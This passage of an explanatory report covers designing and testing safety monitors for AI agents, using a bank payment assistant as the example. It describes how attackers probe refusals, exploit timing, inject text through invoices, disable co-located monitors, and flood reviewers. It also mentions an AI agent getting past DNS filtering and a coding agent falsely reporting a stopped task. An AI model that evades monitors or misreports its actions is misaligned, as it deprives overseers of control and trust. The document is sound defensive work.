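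These rules alone were not enough, so the researchers let the monitor and an attacker improve against each other. They wrote 65 pairs of tasks, each with a harmless goal and a harmful one in the same setting. The attacker read every refusal and tried again. After each round, a language model studied what had gone wrong and revised a library of written guidance on when to block and what to say. If a harmful goal succeeded after a refusal, the block had been too narrow or the message too revealing, whereas a harmless goal's success meant the message had been useful. The models' weights never changed, so what the monitor learned is in the written guidance, where people can read it.

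The researchers then froze the library and tested it on 677 scenarios adapted from existing benchmarks for agents. In 474 of these, an honest user gives the agent a task and an attacker interferes. The attacker had five attempts at each scenario, and the researchers counted a success if any of them worked. On average across three agents, attack success fell from 78.4% with no monitor to 14.1% with the learned one. With the best competing monitor, it was 55.0%. In the other 203 scenarios, the attacker is the user, such as a thief using a stolen bank login. The same version of the monitor reduced average attack success in these scenarios from 62.5% to 27.5%. This reduction is smaller, perhaps because the monitor has no honest request to compare the action with.

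To find out how much the messages mattered, the researchers ran one agent with several versions of a weaker monitor.

| Monitor | Attack success | Honest tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| Silent refusals | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Explanations under hand-written rules | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Learned decisions and messages | 31.1% | 68.4% |

Explanations under hand-written rules raised attack success by 9 percentage points but honest completions by only 1.5. The learned version was about as safe as silence, with a 0.8-point difference in attack success, and raised honest completions by 9.8 points. With 474 scenarios, the sampling error on each figure is roughly 2 points, so the 0.8-point difference could easily be chance, but the 9-point and 9.8-point differences are probably real.

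The last row changes both the monitor's decisions and its messages, so it cannot show the effect of the messages alone. A further test with a stronger monitor separates the two effects. With learned decisions and a fixed refusal, the agent completed 60.1% of honest tasks under attack. With the same library and the learned messages, it completed 86.1%, and attack success stayed at about 22%. This is good evidence that a well-chosen message can help an honest user without helping an attacker.

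When the researchers hid the refusals from the attacker during training, attack success in the later test rose to 39.5%, no better than with the hand-written rules. A company that tests its refusal messages only on friendly users may therefore choose messages that leak information.

Man and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences may come from luck in training. Their test attacker adapted during its attempts but could not study the finished monitor at length, and a patient attacker might find messages to exploit. The method also needs an authenticated request, which many products don't keep separately. The bank does keep it separately, so it could reasonably tell the assistant that a payment goes beyond what the customer asked for. It should not reveal the amount or pattern that triggered a block.

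### Making the answers harder to interpret

Whatever message the bank chooses, the rest of the response can still reveal the verdict. Four measures reduce this risk, but each has a drawback.

**Uniform refusals.** The easiest measure is to use the same wording and format for every refusal, whichever component produced it. McKenzie and colleagues found that attackers do better against layered defences when they can see which layer blocked them. If the monitor always uses one fixed sentence while the assistant varies the wording of its own refusals, attackers can recognise the monitor's refusals. The bank would have to replace both kinds of refusal with the same text.

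The bank's engineers need not lose any information. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of how much credit monitors deserve, the monitor replaced the model's answer with a fixed string that the testers knew, so they could count its blocks exactly. In one test, the monitor produced 28 of the 62 refusals and the model produced the other 34. In another setup, the harmful content was in an image that the monitor could not read, and every refusal came from the model. An operator who looked only at the total would have credited the monitor with all of them. The bank should therefore privately record the source of each refusal, even though customers see no difference.

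Withholding detail harms honest users, as the results for silent refusals show, but some of this harm is avoidable. The bank could keep its automatic messages vague and let staff explain more fully by phone once they have verified the caller's identity, since probing by phone is slow.

**Matched response times.** A monitor that blocks a prompt before the assistant starts work will usually answer sooner than an assistant that writes a refusal. The bank can hide this difference by holding early refusals until an ordinary answer would have been ready, without delaying customers whose requests pass. Hiding differences is harder when a slow check runs only on some items, because the bank has to delay the others to match.

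An attacker can often average out random delays by repeating a test. *Deterministically Deterring Timing Attacks in Deterland* (2015), a paper on cloud computing, describes a stronger method called predictive mitigation. The system predicts how long a response should take, using only information that isn't secret, and holds any early response until that time. If a response misses its predicted time, the system switches to a longer prediction. Only these switches leak information, so designers can prove a limit on the total leak.

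Limiting what response times reveal can slow a program down. In a worked example from *Quantitative Mitigation of Timing Side Channels* (2019), an attacker could sort a program's secrets into 10 groups by their timing. Predictive mitigation reduced this to 4 groups but made the program 39.9% slower. A simpler method, which rounded every response up to one of two fixed times, left 2 groups if the attacker did not know what the program was processing, but 7 if they could compare timings across inputs they knew. The figure of 7 is more relevant to a monitor because people who probe one write the inputs themselves. These figures come from a small example and won't carry over directly to a payment monitor, but they suggest that the bank should hide the obvious gap between fast and slow refusals rather than aim for perfectly uniform response times.

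**Delayed account action.** If the bank closes an account straight after a particular payment, the attacker learns that this payment triggered the closure. If it waits and acts on several weeks of evidence, the attacker cannot easily tell which payments led to it. The bank must still stop each suspicious payment while the account stays open, so the delay hides the rule for closing accounts, but the attacker can still see which payments are stopped.

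OpenAI uses accumulated evidence in this way for its most capable hacking models. Its *Cybersecurity checks* states that OpenAI may temporarily revoke access when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, but does not give those thresholds. The customer then receives an error code that names the cybersecurity policy. If the customer's software labels each user with an identifier, OpenAI can restrict a single person after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may cut off the whole organisation, including people who did nothing wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that it may occasionally flag legitimate security research. The restriction lasts seven days, and customers who cannot wait that long can appeal.

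Privacy makes it harder to limit what the monitor's answers reveal. For customers with an agreement that OpenAI will not retain their data, OpenAI also checks individual requests, presumably because it has less history to review. These customers get a more immediate verdict, which is easier to probe.

**Detecting repeated similar queries.** An attacker searching for the boundary between what the monitor allows and what it blocks tends to send many versions of the same item. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting attackers by this pattern. Such a defence stores a compact description of each query and compares every new query with the stored ones. If a new query is too similar to an earlier one, the defence rejects it or flags the account. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports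 that Blacklight, one such defence, reduced the success rate of some leading attacks to as low as 0%. Designers have also used this approach against people who try to copy a model by querying it.

Most of this work concerns image classifiers, and later results are less encouraging. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that comparing queries one pair at a time is weak against attackers who adapt to the comparison, and also flags harmless queries that look alike. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of a series of stills from a security camera. The bank would have the same problem with a company that pays 300 employees on the same day with nearly identical references.

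Designers must also decide whose queries to compare. A separate store for each account is small and avoids confusing one customer with another, but attackers can spread their tests over several accounts. A shared store catches some of these attacks, but it produces more accidental matches and holds much more data. Detectors also keep queries for only a limited time. *Blacklight* (2020) criticises an earlier detector that cleared its memory after each detection, because a persistent attacker with several accounts could carry on. Blacklight clears its shared store about once a day.

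For language models, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, find it promising to judge a user's past queries and answers together, since each may look harmless alone. This approach needs a stable identifier for each user, and they acknowledge that attackers may switch accounts to evade it. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, conclude that when attackers can retry from accounts the service cannot connect, these defences need further support, such as reliable links between a person's accounts or a cost for creating new ones.

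Anthropic found the people copying its models partly by comparing prompts across accounts, where variations of one prompt appeared tens of thousands of times. The bank could compare payments in the same way, and it would have better identity records than Anthropic had. But it would need to keep many customers' payment details in one place, which would give thieves a new target. Many honest payments also look alike, so the bank should have a person review any match rather than block payments on that basis.

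## Placing the monitor outside the reach of the system it watches

An attacker who can only send requests to the bank can learn about the monitor only from what happens to those requests, but one who takes over the assistant may be able to raise the monitor's threshold, switch it off, or bypass it when sending money. Which of these they can do depends mainly on where the monitor runs.

An attacker who hides text in an invoice may steer what the assistant's model writes and which tools it calls. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the assistant's software, or who steers an agent that can run commands, can also run their own code with all the assistant's permissions. Code running next to the monitor may compromise it even if the monitor withstands hidden text.

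### Six places to put a monitor

The table below assumes an attacker who can run code as the assistant. The delays are rough, typical figures for a round trip to the monitor, excluding the monitor's own computation.

| Placement | What the attacker can still change | What the monitor can read | Added delay | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the model's prompt | Everything, and hidden text may be enough | Everything the model reads | Slightly longer prompts | A little extra text on every request |
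| Library in the same process | Its code, thresholds and verdicts | Everything in the program's memory | Under a microsecond | Almost none |
| Separate process | Its files, if both processes share a user account | What the program sends, and what the operating system shows | Tens of microseconds | Some memory and processor time |
| Separate service with its own account and credentials | Only what the assistant sends, unless the attacker takes over a shared machine | What other services send | About a millisecond | Another service to run, with its own keys |
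| Separate virtual machine | Only what the assistant sends, unless the attacker breaks the layer between the machines | What other services send, or the assistant's raw memory | About a millisecond | A second operating system to maintain |
| Separate hardware | Only what the assistant sends, unless the attacker breaks in over the network | What other services send | About a millisecond | Dedicated machines that often sit idle |

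Prompt instructions such as "never pay a new account without asking" can help a model avoid accidental errors. The bank might as well include them, but Li and colleagues are right that such instructions do not enforce anything.

A library is code that the assistant's program loads and calls, such as a function that checks each payment before the program sends it. Hidden text cannot rewrite that function, so a library protects better against attackers who can only supply text. But all the code in a process shares the same memory, so an attacker who can run code there can replace the function with one that always returns "allow".

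If the monitor runs in its own process, the operating system keeps the monitor's memory separate from the assistant's. This gives little protection when both processes run under the same user account, because a process can normally stop the account's other processes and write to the account's files. If the monitor runs under a separate account, the attacker needs administrator rights or a flaw in the operating system to stop the monitor or change its files.

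A monitor that runs as a separate service has its own account and credentials, and other software can reach it only by sending it messages. The attacker can no longer edit the monitor's files from the assistant's account, but the monitor can check only what other services send it.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Several can share one physical machine, and a layer of software called a hypervisor keeps them apart. If the monitor runs outside the assistant's virtual machine, an attacker with full control of the assistant's operating system would still have to break the hypervisor to reach it. Garfinkel and Rosenblum (2003), in *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, argued that this is hard because a hypervisor can be small. They cited two research hypervisors that had only around 30,000 lines of code each, partly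 because neither needed a file system or network software. That is much closer to Anderson's "small enough" than a full operating system. Garfinkel and Rosenblum expected the remaining flaws to be mostly in device drivers, which the hypervisor relies on but which programmers often write without hostile input in mind.

With separate hardware, the monitor and the assistant share only a network. The bank's load is small enough that dedicated machines, including spares, would be a modest expense for a payment system. A million requests a day is about 12 a second. If each check occupies one processor for 50 milliseconds, the average load is 0.6 of a processor, and a peak ten times as high needs six. An enclave offers some of the same protection on a shared machine.

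### Planning the connections before the machines

Designers can also decide which components may communicate before they decide where each one runs. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) proposed planning a secure system as if each component had its own isolated machine, with a few known communication lines between the machines.

Rushby's example is a device that encrypts everything a computer sends over a network. One component handles the computer's side and another handles the network's side, with the encryption hardware between them. The two components also have to exchange unencrypted addressing information, so they need a line that bypasses the encryption. The software on the computer's side is too large to verify, and it could use this line to leak unencrypted data. He therefore put a small program called a censor on the bypass, which checks that everything crossing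 it looks like legitimate addressing information. The censor is then the only security-critical program engineers have to verify. Some data could still leak, hidden in the addresses, but the censor keeps the amount small enough to accept.

The bank can treat its assistant the same way. Since nobody can verify a large language model, the bank can instead verify a small program placed on the only connection between the assistant and the money.

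Separate boxes are expensive when there are many components, so Rushby also proposed the separation kernel, a small piece of software that lets all the components share one processor while behaving as though each had its own machine. Its only function is to guarantee that no information flows between components except through the connections in the plan. Its design does not depend on the security policy, which makes it simpler to verify.

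However, a system can be insecure even if its kernel is sound. The US National Security Agency published requirements for separation kernels in 2007 but withdrew them in 2011, explaining that meeting them did not give enough confidence in the larger system around the kernel. If the bank's plan included a connection from the assistant to the monitor's settings, even a perfect separation kernel would allow it.

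### What a monitor loses by moving away

Garfinkel and Rosenblum studied the drawback of separating an intrusion detector, a program that looks for signs of a break-in, from the machine it protects. An intruder can tamper with a detector or evade it by disguising the break-in. A detector on the machine can list every running program and open file, so it is hard to evade, but an intruder who takes over the machine can blind it. A detector elsewhere on the network is harder to tamper with, but it has to infer what is happening inside the machine from the traffic, so it is easier to evade.

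They proposed virtual machine introspection as a way to get most of both advantages. The protected system runs in a virtual machine, and the detector runs outside and reads that machine's memory through the hypervisor. An intruder who controls everything inside the virtual machine still cannot reach the detector.

The detector reads raw memory, though, which is just numbers. To check whether someone has altered the program that handles logins, the detector first has to find where that program is in memory and which parts of it are currently on disk instead. The operating system would normally provide this information, but the detector cannot rely on it. Garfinkel and Rosenblum therefore wrote a translation library based on how that particular version of the operating system arranged its memory, so a different operating system would need a different library.

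The prototype, Livewire, had six kinds of check. One compared the programs it found in memory with the list that the machine's own tools reported, because intruders often alter those tools to hide their programs. Another protected the core of the operating system and halted the virtual machine if anything tried to change the core. In the test, this check stopped every attack that tried to install a backdoor there. Checks that waited for a forbidden event did not measurably slow a heavy computing task, while checks that searched memory at regular intervals slowed it more the more often they ran. The attacks were all publicly available tools, so the results do not show how Livewire would fare against an intruder who knew about it.

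Such an intruder could try to mislead the translation library, for example by making the operating system use a new table of its core functions while the detector kept checking the old one. Livewire blocked some changes of this kind, but Garfinkel and Rosenblum acknowledged that many other structures remained unprotected. The hypervisor keeps the intruder away from the detector's code, but the intruder can still write to much of the memory the detector has to interpret.

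A monitor for an AI agent has the same difficulty when it reads actions in a raw form, such as shell commands, which is why Sistla and colleagues judge such actions by their effects. The bank can avoid most of the problem by checking payments when they reach the payment service, where each one consists of a payee, an amount and a date, and needs no reconstruction. The bank's monitor can therefore run on a separate machine without losing much of the information it needs.

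### Reading the model from the inside

Ferreira and colleagues distinguish monitors that examine a model's input, its output, or its internal representation of the data. In a language model, the internal representation consists of activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token, or fragment of text. A monitor that reads activations cannot get them from the finished answer, so part of it has to run with the model.

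The best-documented example is Anthropic's classifier system, which has gone through several versions and is meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's prompts and another for the model's answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that some harmful answers look harmless to a classifier that has not read the question. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

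They then added a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the activations. At token t, the probe computes

zₜ = w · ψₜ + b,

where ψₜ is the list of activations from all the layers, w holds one learned weight for each activation, and b is a constant. A higher zₜ means a higher estimated chance of harm. The system keeps a running average of these scores, so that one odd token does not cause a block.

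The probe is hard to train because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe must score the answer while the model is still writing it. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly, so if training gave every token equal weight, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position by exp(z̄ₜ/τ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. Training then concentrates on the passages with the highest scores, and a high score on a harmless exchange gets a heavy penalty.

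The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the activations. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack exercises, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, but the people who wrote them were not trying to beat it. The probe also wrongly flagged more harmless scientific questions than the classifier did. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone.

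In the final system, the probe checks every exchange while the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier).

Anthropic tested a probe that screens traffic for the main classifier on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records its verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent only about 5.5% of the traffic to the main classifier, which explains most of the saving in compute. In an earlier version, a classifier that used about a third as much compute as the main one did the first check and passed on about 10%. If one check by the main classifier counts as one unit of compute, the earlier version used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. The version with the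 probe uses about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth as much.

| System | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

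The table gives costs relative to the older classifiers, not to the model they protect. The original system added 23% to the cost of running the model. If the older version in the table also added about 23%, the final system adds a little under 1%.

The 0.05% refusal rate includes any requests that were harmful, so it is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system would have wrongly blocked. At the bank's volume, this would be at most 500 false blocks a day, although a payment monitor might do worse. The paper compares 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system, but its own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, which suggests that much of the improvement came from something other than the probe. Both intermediate versions had lower refusal rates than the final one.

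The evidence on security is weaker than the decimal places make it look. A weakness counted as serious if an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system and 13 in 695,000 on the older one. If the two systems were equally strong and the attempts independent, a result at least this favourable to the final system would occur about one time in seven. The large saving does not seem to have made the system obviously weaker.

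The probe has no network address of its own, so outsiders cannot call it directly and can learn about it only through the product's behaviour. But it has to run on the model's server, and an attacker who controls that server can read the probe's weights (only about 188,000 in the example above) or set its score to zero. The classifier receives only what the probe passes on, so a score fixed at zero also stops the classifier from checking anything.

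This is less of a risk for a system like the bank's, because the model and the agent program that carries out its tool calls can run on different machines. An attacker who takes over the agent program then has no access to the model's server and cannot alter the probe. The probe needs access to the model's activations, so if the bank rents its model from a supplier, the supplier has to run the probe. A new model also needs a newly trained probe, just as Livewire needed a new translation library for each operating system.

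The bank could use a probe as extra evidence, but it shouldn't use the probe to choose which payments get a full check. Cunningham and colleagues needed a filter that used little compute because they had to check long conversations. Payments are short enough for the bank to run the full check on every one, using a separate machine.

### Building the separation and testing it

A network diagram shows what somebody intended, so every part of the separation needs a test on the running system.

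Anderson's requirement that the check always run means that every action must pass through a single point. At the bank, this is the payment service, the only software with credentials that the payment network accepts. The payment service itself must query the monitor, because a compromised assistant could ignore a "block". It must then send exactly the payment that the monitor checked and use each "allow" only once. Otherwise, an approval for a €50 bill might be used for a €5,000 transfer. To test this, engineers log in as the assistant and try every way of moving money that the bank offers, including standing orders and changes to saved payees. The bank also compares its ledger with the monitor's records each night to find any payment by the assistant that lacks its own "allow" and therefore bypassed the monitor.

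The monitor should accept only requests with one fixed list of fields, each with a set type and maximum size. It should reply only with "allow", "block" or "escalate". Engineers test this by trying to connect to the monitor from every neighbouring machine, on every network port. Only the payment service should get an answer, and only on one port. They then send requests with missing, extra and oversized fields, all of which the monitor should reject before its classifier reads them. They should also test outgoing connections. The Press Trust of India reported that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a training run got past DNS filtering, which restricts the lookups that turn website names into addresses.

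Engineers can easily test whether the credentials are separate. They collect every key and password they can find on the assistant's machine, including any in memory, and try each one on the monitor, its storage and the system that installs its updates. None should work. The monitor's own account needs limits too, in case someone breaks into the monitor. Garfinkel and Rosenblum wanted to ensure that an intruder who captured their detector could at worst halt the machine it watched. The bank cannot quite achieve this, since a captured monitor could approve harmful payments, but it can make sure that the monitor holds no key for making payments.

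The monitor's code, weights, thresholds and rules should be in files that the running monitor can read but not change, so that an attacker who gets into it cannot alter them permanently. To test this, engineers log in with the monitor's own account and try to write to each file. Every attempt should fail. They also compare a hash of the files, a short code that in practice changes whenever the contents do, with the hash of the approved version. An attacker can still alter a program in memory and leave its file untouched, so Livewire also hashed the parts of a running program that should never change. It could check only the parts that were in memory at the time, so the bank should repeat the test regularly.

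The monitor's logs have to leave its machine, but nothing needs to come back. A firewall can enforce this in software. A data diode gives stronger protection because it physically carries data in one direction only, often with a light source at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), part of the New Zealand government's security manual, describes using diodes on one-way links to protect the more highly classified network. Such links often let data into a secret network and nothing out, whereas the bank would install its diode the other way round, to let records out of the monitor and no commands in.

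Diodes have practical drawbacks. OT Security Notes' *Data Diodes* (2026), teaching notes on industrial networks, points out that common protocols rely on replies, so they need extra software on each side. Staff also cannot log in through the link to make repairs. And a diode can have management interfaces. The certification document for one product, from OPSWAT (2024), covers the sending and receiving software but leaves out the web interface and the configuration database, so the bank would have to secure those separately.

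Engineers test the link by trying to send data from the log store to the monitor, where nothing should arrive. They should also watch how much data crosses, as GCSB recommends. If each of the bank's million daily records takes 2 kilobytes, the total should be about 2 gigabytes a day. A sudden rise could mean that someone is using the link to steal customer data, which a diode does not prevent. A fall could mean that the monitor has stopped recording. The monitor receives no confirmation that a record arrived, so it should number each one to let the log store detect gaps.

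Invoices need special care because the software that extracts their text is complicated, and a malformed file can crash it or let an attacker take control of it. Garfinkel and Rosenblum considered the equivalent part of Livewire, the translation library, the most exposed. They ran it in its own process with very few permissions, so that the rest of the detector could kill and restart it if it hung. The bank can start a new process for each invoice, with no network access, no credentials, and limits on time and memory. The monitor destroys the process after it returns plain text of a limited length.

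To test this, engineers submit files that make the process crash, hang or use too much memory. The monitor should keep handling other payments, and the process should leave nothing behind. Engineers need to check the machine's list of running processes directly. When Li and colleagues told one coding agent to stop a task, it reported success, but the process kept running.

### The bank's design, connection by connection

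These steps give the bank a plan in Rushby's style, with the monitor on its own hardware and the assistant, the banking app and the payment service each on separate machines.

| From | To | What crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Banking app | The request and any invoice |
| Banking app | Assistant | A copy of the request and the invoice |
| Banking app | Payment service | The original request and invoice, with the app's digital signature |
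| Assistant | Payment service | Proposed payments, in a fixed format |
| Ledger | Payment service | The account's payment history |
| Payment service | Monitor | The proposed payment, the signed request and invoice, and the history, in one message |
| Monitor | Disposable process | The invoice file |
| Disposable process | Monitor | Plain text of limited length |
| Monitor | Payment service | Allow, block or escalate |
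| Payment service | Staff | Escalated payments |
| Payment service | Payment network | Approved payments |
| Payment service | Assistant | Whether the payment went through, with a general reason if it did not |
| Monitor | Log store | Numbered records, one way |

Staff can install new versions of the monitor through one further connection, which the assistant cannot use. The assistant has no connection to the monitor, the log store or the payment network.

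Suppose a customer uploads a plumber's invoice and asks the assistant to pay it, but hidden text in the file directs the money to a thief's account. The assistant follows the hidden text and proposes paying the thief. The payment service sends this proposal to the monitor, along with the customer's signed request and the original invoice. The monitor can check the payee against the account printed on the invoice and the plumber's earlier payments, and block the transfer because they differ. An attacker who runs code as the assistant could propose many more payments, but could not forge the customer's request or swap the invoice, because the monitor's copies never pass through the assistant.

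The design gives much less protection if the thief intercepts the plumber's real invoice and changes the account number before the customer receives it. The request, the invoice and the payment then all agree, so moving the monitor further from the system would not help. Only the payment history can reveal that the account is new, and only if the customer has paid this plumber before.

The payment service has become as critical as the monitor, since an attacker who controlled it could send money without getting the monitor's verdict. The bank should therefore keep it as small as Rushby's censor, with just enough code to gather the evidence, query the monitor, and act on the verdict. If developers later want to add a feature, such as currency conversion or spending reports, they should put it in another service.

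## Deciding what happens when the monitor fails or is flooded

The bank's payment service now sends no money until a separate machine returns a verdict, so the designers have to decide what happens when no verdict arrives. A system fails closed if it then blocks the item, and fails open if it lets the item through. The payment service has to enforce whichever rule they choose, because a crashed monitor cannot.

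Running the monitor separately from the assistant makes missing verdicts more common. A monitor that runs as a library usually stops only when the assistant's program stops, and then there is nothing left to check. A monitor on its own machine can become unavailable while the assistant keeps working. The network link may break, or the monitor may take longer to answer than the payment service will wait. If items arrive faster than the monitor can check them, they queue until the later ones time out. A rented monitor can also return an error instead of a verdict. AWS's *Troubleshooting API error codes* lists an error for customers who exceed their account's quota on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.

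An attacker can exploit these failures without changing any verdict, either by trying to stop the monitor from giving verdicts, in the hope that the system fails open, or by triggering more alarms than staff can review.

### How existing products fail

Li and colleagues tested what happens when the model-based monitors in Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's Codex CLI get no usable answer from their model. They subjected each monitor to five kinds of failure: a malformed reply, an empty reply, an HTTP error, a dropped connection, and 100 seconds of silence. In all ten cases the product blocked the action, but only after 1 to 3 minutes of retries.

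Such a test is easy to misread if it ends before the monitor times out, because the action has not happened yet but might still go ahead. Li and colleagues made this mistake at least once and corrected it before reporting their results. When the bank tests its own payment service, it should wait until well after the timeout and then check the ledger.

The slow retries would be a bigger problem for the bank than for one developer at a keyboard. At 12 requests a second, a delay of 1 to 3 minutes would leave between 700 and 2,100 requests waiting at any moment, compared with fewer than one when a check takes 50 milliseconds. The payment service might run out of memory or connections and fail too. Three retries per request would also quadruple the load on the monitor when it can least handle it. The bank is better off with a timeout of a few seconds and a single retry.

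Two large cloud providers chose to fail open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, as of April 2026, if the filter for OpenAI models on Azure is down or too slow, the request completes without it. The application receives the usual success code, with an error message inside the filter's results. A developer who never looks for that message will assume the answer was checked.

Google's equivalent is Model Armor, which screens prompts and answers for its Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips screening if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or is not available in the region. When customers have set Model Armor to block, the platform still reports configuration errors such as missing permissions or an exceeded quota.

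Other vendors' products fail closed by default. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting applications, offers a gateway that sends prompts to Amazon's guardrails. The gateway rejects a request if the guardrail call fails or takes longer than five seconds, although customers can change the time limit or set the gateway to fail open.

Failing open is easier to justify for a chatbot, where a missed check usually means one bad answer, than for an agent that moves money. But developers can use the same filter for either. An Azure customer can make its own application fail closed by discarding any answer that comes with the error message. The bank's payment service should likewise treat a malformed reply or an error message as no verdict.

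Items can also go unchecked when everything is working. Google's integration does not support screening prompts that contain documents such as PDFs, so a company that wants to screen PDF invoices has to call Model Armor directly. The bank therefore needs a rule for files its monitor cannot read as well as one for outages.

### What an outage costs

Suppose the payment service and the monitor each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. The bank can send checked payments only while both are working, which is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8% of the time. Adding the monitor raises the yearly outage from about 8.8 hours to 17.5.

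A second copy of the monitor would remove most of this downtime. If the copies failed independently, both would be down at the same time for only about 32 seconds a year. In practice they will sometimes fail together, because the same oversized invoice or faulty update can stop both.

If the bank failed open, its customers would not notice the monitor's 8.8 hours of outage, but about 365,000 requests a year would go unchecked. About 37 of them would be harmful at the bank's usual rate of 1 in 10,000. Suppose the bank has improved its monitor to catch 95 of the day's 100 harmful requests. The monitor still misses 1,825 a year, so failing open would add only about 2% to the harmful requests that get through. That increase might seem acceptable if it avoids interrupting 365,000 requests.

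The calculation holds only if outages happen at random. A thief who can cause or notice an outage will save harmful requests for it. If a day's 100 harmful requests all arrived while the monitor was down, 100 would pass instead of five. The bank should therefore choose its rule on the assumption that an attacker decides when the monitor fails.

Attackers can sometimes do this through the data route. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that outsiders could slow down guardrails built on language models, in one case by a factor of 148, and that they could bypass a guardrail this way if it failed open. If the bank's check normally took 50 milliseconds, the same slowdown would make it take 7.4 seconds, longer than MuleSoft's default timeout.

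The bank can reduce this risk by limiting how much work any one item can cause. A classifier that reads a fixed amount of text and returns a number takes about the same time on every item, whereas a model that reasons in text before answering may take much longer. Monitors also differ in how much they read. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code's monitor read 30,000 to 180,000 tokens for each action it checked, and Codex CLI's read about 6,000. If an item exceeds the bank's limit on time or length, the payment service should treat it as having no verdict.

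### When the monitor raises too many alarms

A working monitor can overload people as well as machines. Suppose the bank's improved monitor flags 0.5% of harmless requests, and people review everything it flags. Each day it raises 95 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only 1.9% of alarms are real. At two minutes per alarm, the reviews take about 170 hours a day, enough to occupy 24 people for seven hours each.

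An attacker who cannot get a wrong decision past the monitor can still add to this load by trying to make it escalate everything to the human planners. Arunkumar and colleagues call this forced abstention and measured it on their engine monitor. They designed a small distortion of the sensor readings to set off the monitor, which then escalated 96.1% of queries, compared with about 8% without interference. A version that compared each prediction with a shorter history escalated 98.8%.

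The agent made no wrong decisions under this attack, but it did almost no useful work. The researchers estimated that escalation cost $43 per decision under attack and $3.60 on clean data, at about $45 for each case that a person handled. The total cost on clean data was $6.90 per decision because the system also ordered some unnecessary maintenance.

Arunkumar and colleagues argue that a monitor which blocked silently would avoid the problem, but that operators could not use it because people need to review doubtful decisions. Silent blocking would spare the planners, but it would not keep the agent working, since it would stop the same 96% of decisions. They also point out that the attack is easy to notice, because an escalation rate far above the rate on clean data across many machines suggests an attack. They recommend limiting how often each machine can escalate and deciding in advance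 what happens when people cannot keep up, but they tested neither measure.

In this experiment, the attacker could distort every reading the monitor used. An attacker at the bank could write only their own requests and invoices, so most honest customers' payments would still pass. The weak point is that all the alarms go to the same reviewers. If attackers sent 10,000 suspicious payments in a day, only 1% of the bank's traffic, the review work would roughly triple, from 170 hours to 500. If the staff still had only 170 hours, they would have about 40 seconds per alarm instead of two minutes and could more easily overlook a harmful payment.

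The bank could limit how many places each account or payee can take in the review queue, and let a reviewer decide on all payments to the same payee together. Attackers with many stolen accounts can get around the per-account limit, but they still have to collect the money somewhere, so grouping by payee is more useful. Grouping helps less if they only want to waste the reviewers' time, because they can name thousands of unrelated payees. When the queue is full, the bank should hold newly flagged payments or refuse them when they time out. If it released them to clear the backlog, an attacker could get a payment through by filling the queue.

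Staff can also watch the alarm rate, which the bank expects to be about 212 an hour. If alarms were independent, the count would usually stay within 30 of that, so 300 in an hour would be strong evidence that something had changed. But alarms rise and fall with paydays and holidays, so the bank should compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks. A sudden rise may also come from a fault in the monitor, so staff need to look at the flagged payments to find the cause.

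### Choosing a rule for each action

Failing closed can be unsafe. If the engine monitor stopped working and the system blocked all the agent's orders, a worn engine might stay in service because nobody received the repair order. For each action, the designers therefore have to consider whether somebody can undo it, how much could go wrong before they do, and who would suffer if it were late.

| Action by the assistant | If there is no verdict | Reason |
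|---|---|---|
| Giving the branch's opening hours | Proceeds | A mistake moves no money |
| Freezing a card | Proceeds | A delay would help a thief, and the customer can unfreeze the card |
| Moving money between the customer's own accounts | Proceeds | The money stays in the bank, and any payment out still needs a verdict |
| Paying a payee the customer has paid before | Waits until the end of the day | A short delay is usually harmless, but the amount could be wrong |
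| Making an instant payment to a new payee | Refused | The bank may not get the money back, and the customer can phone instead |
| Changing the account number of a saved payee | Refused | Later payments to a thief would look familiar |

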